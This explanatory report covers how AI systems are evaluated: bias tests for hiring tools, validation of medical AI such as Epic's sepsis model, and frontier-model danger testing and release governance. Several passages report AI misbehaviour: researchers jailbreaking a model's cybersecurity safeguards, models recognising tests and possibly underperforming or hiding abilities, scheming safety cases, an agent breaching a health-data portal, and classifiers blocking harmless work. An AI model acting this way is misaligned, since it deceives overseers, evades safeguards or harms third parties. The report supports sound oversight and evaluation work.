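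Across the eight models, the correlation between association and biased decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation is weak evidence on its own. The decisions also showed hardly any bias for a question set to predict. The study shows that a strong association need not lead to biased treatment, but it is weaker evidence that question sets would fail to identify a model that does discriminate. Abdullah X also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of measure.

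The problem extends beyond bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see whether they measured what they were meant to measure, and found that nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area. Question sets can still help a developer spot stereotypes that might appear in a chatbot's answers, but an employer choosing a ranking tool should give much more weight to tests of the decisions the tool will make.

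### A minimum test plan for the ranking tool

Before using the ranking tool on real applicants, an employer or its vendor could take these steps:

1. *Fix the set-up.* Write down the model version, prompt, answer format and cut-off score, along with the largest gap between groups that the employer will accept. Test the complete product in that form.
2. *Check that it recognises merit.* Take realistic résumés for the employer's own jobs, remove or add relevant qualifications, and see whether the rankings move the right way. Include candidates close to the cut-off, where small differences decide the outcome.
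3. *Run matched profiles.* Vary names and explicit signals separately, using several equally common names for each group, and cover disability, age and combinations of race and sex. Include versions with no name, because *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored any named résumé lower than a nameless one and others scored it higher.
4. *Change things that shouldn't matter.* Vary the order of the candidates, the layout and the hobbies. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that a model's skill at recognising better candidates did not guarantee stable decisions when only the presentation changed. Hide instructions in a few résumés as well.
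5. *Test the test.* Deliberately lower one group's results by a known amount and check that the analysis finds the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran did this and recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 places, but they could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.
6. *Use enough pairs.* Suppose the tool makes a split decision in 4% of pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap in shortlisting rates then takes about 800 pairs, and a one-point gap takes about 3,100. The numbers are higher if many pairs come from the same résumé.
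7. *Run it on past applicants.* Matched profiles can't reveal a tool that undervalues experience more common in one group, so calculate the selection-rate ratio on real applications too.

The tool passes only if the whole confidence interval for each gap lies within the limit set in step 1.

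## How is it shown that a system works?

Showing that a system works means supporting four separate claims, and any of them can be true while the next is false. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants can pass every bias test and still pick people who do the job badly.

| Claim | Study that tests it | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate on test data | *Held-out data*: the developer sets some records aside before training and scores the system on them | Whether it works on anyone else's records |
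| It is accurate at a new site | *External validation*: researchers score it on cases from a place that played no part in building it | Whether its outputs come early enough to help |
| It is useful to the people who use it | *Silent trial*: the system runs on live cases and stores its outputs, but staff don't see them | What people do once they see the outputs |
| It leads to better outcomes than what it replaces | *Randomised trial*: chance decides which cases get the system | Whether the next version works as well |

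Most of the examples below come from medicine, which has long experience of all four kinds of study.

### Alarms for a rare condition

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 hospital patients for a condition that 2% of them have. It detects 90% of the patients who have the condition (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*). It therefore raises an alarm for 18 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without it. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

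On a ward with a base rate of 10%, half of the same tool's alarms would be correct. On the first ward, catching every case would raise the share of correct alarms only from 16% to 17%, whereas raising the specificity to 99% would bring it to 65%.

Developers often report a different figure, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so a tool with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

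### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

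- *Discrimination*: the AUC was 0.63.
- *Sensitivity*: the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, so it caught 33%.
- *Alert burden*: it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and about 12% of those patients had sepsis.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The figure comes from the study, which counted patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up about one in 38 patients with an alert. Whether a hospital should accept that ratio depends on how long each check takes and what else the nurses would be doing.

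The two AUCs differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A later analysis of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment had begun, which is too late to be much use to a doctor.

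Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model caught 14.7% of cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

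Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model performed better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old model.

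The hospital with the best AUC did not have the most reliable alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92, but only 1.8% of patients developed sepsis and 20% of flagged patients had it. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, sepsis was more than three times as common, and 26% of flagged patients had it. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

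Even with the new model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis starting within the next 12 hours. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model.

### Would the alerts help anyone?

Silent trials hide a system's outputs from staff, so an alert can't influence the decisions used to judge whether it was correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. In their study the old model ran silently, but the new one was already sending alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so any inflation was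 probably small.

Running a model on live cases also shows how early its warnings come. When the new model was right, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. A silent trial can count the alerts, but it can't measure how many staff can tolerate. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

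To find out what people do with an output, researchers have to show it to them. In a trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how people use chatbots for medical questions. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models.

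| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. The researchers also ran the test with simulated patients instead of people, which was much cheaper but did not predict these failures.

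All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Models with more medical knowledge would have done little to help people identify conditions, since these models already got 95% right when given the full description. A newer chatbot might do better by asking about the missing symptoms, but only another trial with real users could show whether it does.

### Do outcomes improve?

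A randomised trial compares a system with what people would otherwise have used. For example, one experiment randomly assigned job applicants to a human or an AI interviewer. Three randomised trials of sepsis alerts produced different results.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes two studies in which alerts helped. In the first, of 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days against 22.5. The trial tested the alert and the message together, so it can't show which made the difference. In the second, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes.

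The third trial tested an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, by switching it on at different sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that about 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert.

These alerts can therefore speed up treatment, but a hospital can't assume they will. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The first review also covers two non-randomised studies that reported effects on mortality, but patients whose doctors respond quickly to an alert may differ in other ways from those whose doctors don't.

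### The evidence behind cleared medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many AI systems. By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices had gone through a route called *510(k)*, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In this route, the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have had little testing.

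Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public summaries of 903 devices. Of these summaries, 56% reported a study of how the device performed in clinical use, 24% stated that there had been no such study, and the rest did not specify. Only 12 of the 505 reported studies were randomised, and at least 193 used existing records. About half of the summaries did not give the study design.

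*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports registered trials for 34 devices. Only three of those trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The title overstates the finding, because the search relied mainly on links from the FDA's own pages and would have missed studies that the FDA did not link to. The paper acknowledges a possible undercount. It also has no comparison with devices that don't use AI. Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. More than three-quarters of these devices are for radiology, and a tool that only measures an organ faster could reasonably be judged on speed and accuracy. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, about 98% would have no such trial.

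Two studies examined whether untested devices cause more problems later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it.

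Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank when the researchers took other features into account. For a typical device, their model predicted a 4.9% chance of recall in the first year if it had no study and 3.7% if it had one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Whether the device included hardware mattered far more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices.

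Recalls are a poor measure of whether a device works. A company may recall a useful scanner because a part overheats, and a harmless but ineffective program can stay on sale for years.

### What the FDA requires in 2026

The 510(k) route still does not require a developer to test a device prospectively on patients. A device with no equivalent on the market goes through a stricter review called *De Novo*, and the riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, for which the developer must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

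The FDA has made it easier to update AI software. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can describe the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

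In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on software that supports clinical decisions. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the agency will not enforce its rules for certain prediction software, and it has withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

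There are no rules yet for generative AI, which includes chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In a discussion paper that August, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to assess such devices. It suggested basing its requirements on how independently a device acts and how serious its clinical role is, and proposed a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes this as benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The Oxford trial is a good argument for the second step, because the three models identified conditions very well on their own but less well when people used them.

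The FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported weighing autonomy and consequences together, but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

### Are trials too slow for software?

Developers may update an AI system every month, while a trial can take years. Abulibdeh and colleagues want more trials but admit that the version tested may be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

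This objection is strong for trials that measure deaths but weak for trials that measure faster treatment. Suppose a health system wants to detect an improvement like the one in Thailand, from 60% to 68% of sepsis patients getting antibiotics within an hour. If patients are assigned individually, the trial needs about 1,100 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Emory recorded 1,880 in two months, so it could finish in about five weeks. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% takes about 27,000 patients. That would take Emory almost two and a half years, and all four health systems in the 2026 study together about a year and a half.

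A hospital can test a new version of a system on last year's patient records before switching it on, then run it beside the old one for a few weeks without showing staff its output. The developer could repeat these checks, under a plan agreed in advance, after every change that might affect the output. If hospitals had run these checks on the first sepsis model, using their own definition of sepsis, many would have found the false alarms before nurses began receiving them.

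*Staged release* can also produce evidence on outcomes without delaying a product until a long trial ends. A health system that can't install a tool everywhere at once can choose the order of sites at random, as in the septic-shock trial, and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: tests on varied past records before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards that measures patients' health. By the calculation above, 2,000 patients would be far too few to detect a one-point fall in deaths, but enough to detect larger effects or changes in more common outcomes.

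Under staged release, a developer has less reason to finish the last stage once it is selling the product. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirming data. This would put some pressure on developers, but a regulator might find it hard to withdraw a tool that hundreds of hospitals already depend on.

Long trials are still worth running for systems that could cause deaths, even if the software changes during the trial. The trial can test a policy, such as sending sepsis alerts to a pharmacist, while the developer keeps improving the underlying model. The result should still apply to a later version if that version is at least as accurate and staff use it in the same way. A hospital can check both conditions quickly.

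## How are the most capable models tested for danger, and who can delay a release?

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, test them for abilities that a catastrophe would require. They test for abilities because nobody can run a trial of terrorist attacks the way a hospital can test a sepsis alert, by comparing patients whose doctors see it with patients whose doctors don't. A *capability evaluation* checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers publish the results at release in a *system card*, which can run to more than 300 pages.

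This section uses two releases by the developer Anthropic in 2026 as examples. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners.

### From a named harm to a decision

Assessors begin by naming a harm and setting a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the developer has to take extra precautions. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

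- *CB-1*: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- *CB-2*: the model can replace the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

Thresholds cover only the harms somebody thought to include, and the danger that made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview was not among them. Early training results suggested the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage its internal systems before giving staff wide access, which it did on February 24. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

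Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concludes that catastrophic risk was low in the four areas assessed under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models acting against their developer's intentions, and automated research. The policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, according to a footnote, but the company offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. The skills that help defenders find flaws could also help attackers exploit them if the model were available to everyone.

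The next step is *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers could mistake its reluctance for inability. For many of its weapons tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse. Experts worked with it using web search and research tools. An *uplift trial* measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. In one such trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better.

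Anthropic's strongest evidence on CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to write a plan. Three teams included a plant-disease specialist. Two of the other three teams beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured this. The ranking is also thin evidence, because teams without a plant-disease specialist would take the top two places one time in five if the order were random.

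Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. A model below a threshold can therefore still be dangerous, and Anthropic added new biology safeguards to Fable 5 without waiting for it to reach CB-2.

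Those safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When one is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic had staff, outside testers and the UK government's AI Security Institute try to get around the cybersecurity safeguards. The company concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

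Strict classifiers also block a lot of harmless work. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so they would be less likely to miss a dangerous one.

Finally, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. It admitted that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model, but did not think such states were prioritizing this. Anthropic used external evaluators,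 but it ran most of the tests itself, set the thresholds, and decided how much risk to accept.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's conduct against its own policy. A blog post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company published its analysis of Mythos Preview's risks later than the policy required.

### Why a passed test may mislead

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update because none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Tests that do measure the relevant behavior can also give misleading results.

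Weak elicitation is one reason. Testers may give a model too few attempts, poor tools or unclear instructions, while attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but an attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

Rare behaviour is hard to find for a similar reason. Suppose a model does something destructive in one of every 10,000 sessions. Testers who run 1,000 sessions have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Even if all 1,000 go well, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 incidents in a million sessions.

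Short testing times make both problems worse. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around those safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

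Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws and write the same code. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

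The disagreement arose partly because the industry has no common scale for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic and its partners are drafting one that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

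Models may also recognise that they are in a test, as chatbots often did with matched résumés. A frontier model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, and the model's written reasoning did not always reveal it. The company therefore looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity and tried suppressing them to see whether its behaviour changed. On a small share of the biology tasks, the helpful-only version also showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming. This shows that removing a model's refusal training does not guarantee full effort, though Anthropic does not think the problem significantly affected its conclusions.

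### Safety cases

A list of test results doesn't explain why a model is safe. A *safety case* tries to do that with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm this way, in two steps:

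1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most capable humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. But DeepMind's tests of Gemini bear only on the second, because a poor stealth score can't show that stealth is necessary.

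*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the first statement with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change passed ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

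The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. The examples undermine DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight is enough to stop anyone but a highly skilled saboteur from doing severe harm. DeepMind had supported that assumption mainly with a short analogy to human employees. But both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could plan severe harm unnoticed.

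The reviewers also found it hard to tell what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in it, or explained whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still praised the case as unusually explicit, and they could find these gaps only because DeepMind had published it.

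Another of their objections applies to any argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities. Developers are trying to make models more capable, and some of the abilities that would make scheming dangerous also make a model more useful. A safety case of this kind therefore needs to state which results would invalidate it.

Anthropic used an argument of this kind about automated research, concluding that Mythos 5 could not dramatically speed up AI development partly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's own researchers. Tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, were consistent with that conclusion. But developers are working to make models more capable, which would remove the protection that limited capability provides.

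Anthropic is also unsure how long its methods will work against *misalignment*, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but warned that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced models.

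Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" when it released Fable 5, but raised the rating to "low" in the system card for its next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Who can delay a release in the United States?

The developer can always delay its own model, as Anthropic did in April. The government's formal arrangements are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a framework under which developers give the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities by its August deadline but did not disclose the contents.

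On September 29, six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments and no dates. The administration and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting announced on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- *By December 31, 2026*: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
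- *By January 31, 2027*: put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies face no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Nothing in these commitments makes a release wait for an audit.

But the government had already shown in June that it could stop a model. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to about 100 organisations, described in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) as "certain trusted partners". It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back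 the next day, 19 days after the controls were imposed.

The order affected other developers too. After talking to officials, OpenAI initially limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes this as a government request. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

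These actions seem inconsistent with the administration's general policy, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as removing obstacles to AI innovation. They also stretch the law involved. Export controls are aimed at foreign access, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which is promoting a bill to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

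Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think that a licensing law, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Events in June support this view. Anthropic needed permission to restore its models, and OpenAI changed its plans after talking to officials. But no published rule requires every developer to get approval, and testing seems to be voluntary, backed by the threat of an improvised order. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet or how often the government objects.

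### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would define this power more clearly. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
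| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | The government approves the model | The government does not block the model; no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, although only MONITOR has a full licensing system. SAFE covers models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells. This matters because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of AI research,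 which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in only two months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also promises civil penalties and describes the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

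FRONTIER leaves more to the developer. Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, developers would write safety frameworks that meet minimum requirements. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that check them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents. These include cases outside a test in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk.

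Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026).

### Europe, the states and Australia

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to have. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models, try to make them fail, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release, but the European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, can evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No law written for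 AI gives the US government as clear a power to stop a model.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but it has no power to approve models in advance.

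FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. The risk of a model contributing to thousands of small frauds would not count, however large the total loss.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI companies. Faster incident reporting would address the three-month delay, but a test before release would have helped only if it had shown that the agent might breach a portal like this.

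### Voluntary access, mandatory tests or licences?

Voluntary access is the quickest option because it needs no new law. Officials and developers can also change the tests as models change. It relies on developers' cooperation, which testers need anyway because developers know their models best. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

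The weakness is that a company can refuse, or offer too little. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Mandatory testing would stop the least careful developer from opting out and would place the same burden on every company. But a test can delay a release only if someone can act on a bad result, and the evaluator needs enough staff to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be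 faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

Licensing goes further than mandatory testing because it keeps a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. An overworked regulator therefore delays harmless models under licensing, whereas under mandatory testing it may let a dangerous one through by default. Approval is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and most AI medical devices reached the American market without a randomised trial.

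Security specialists object that any delay also keeps a model from people who would use it to repair flaws. The June order cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, including the National Security Agency, while Chinese models that anyone can download were beginning to show similar abilities. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". The objection is strong when rival models can do the same things, but weaker when a model is months ahead, because a staged release then gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic followed that reasoning with Mythos Preview.

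Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But a draft bill it circulated to lawmakers in October was weaker than FRONTIER, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

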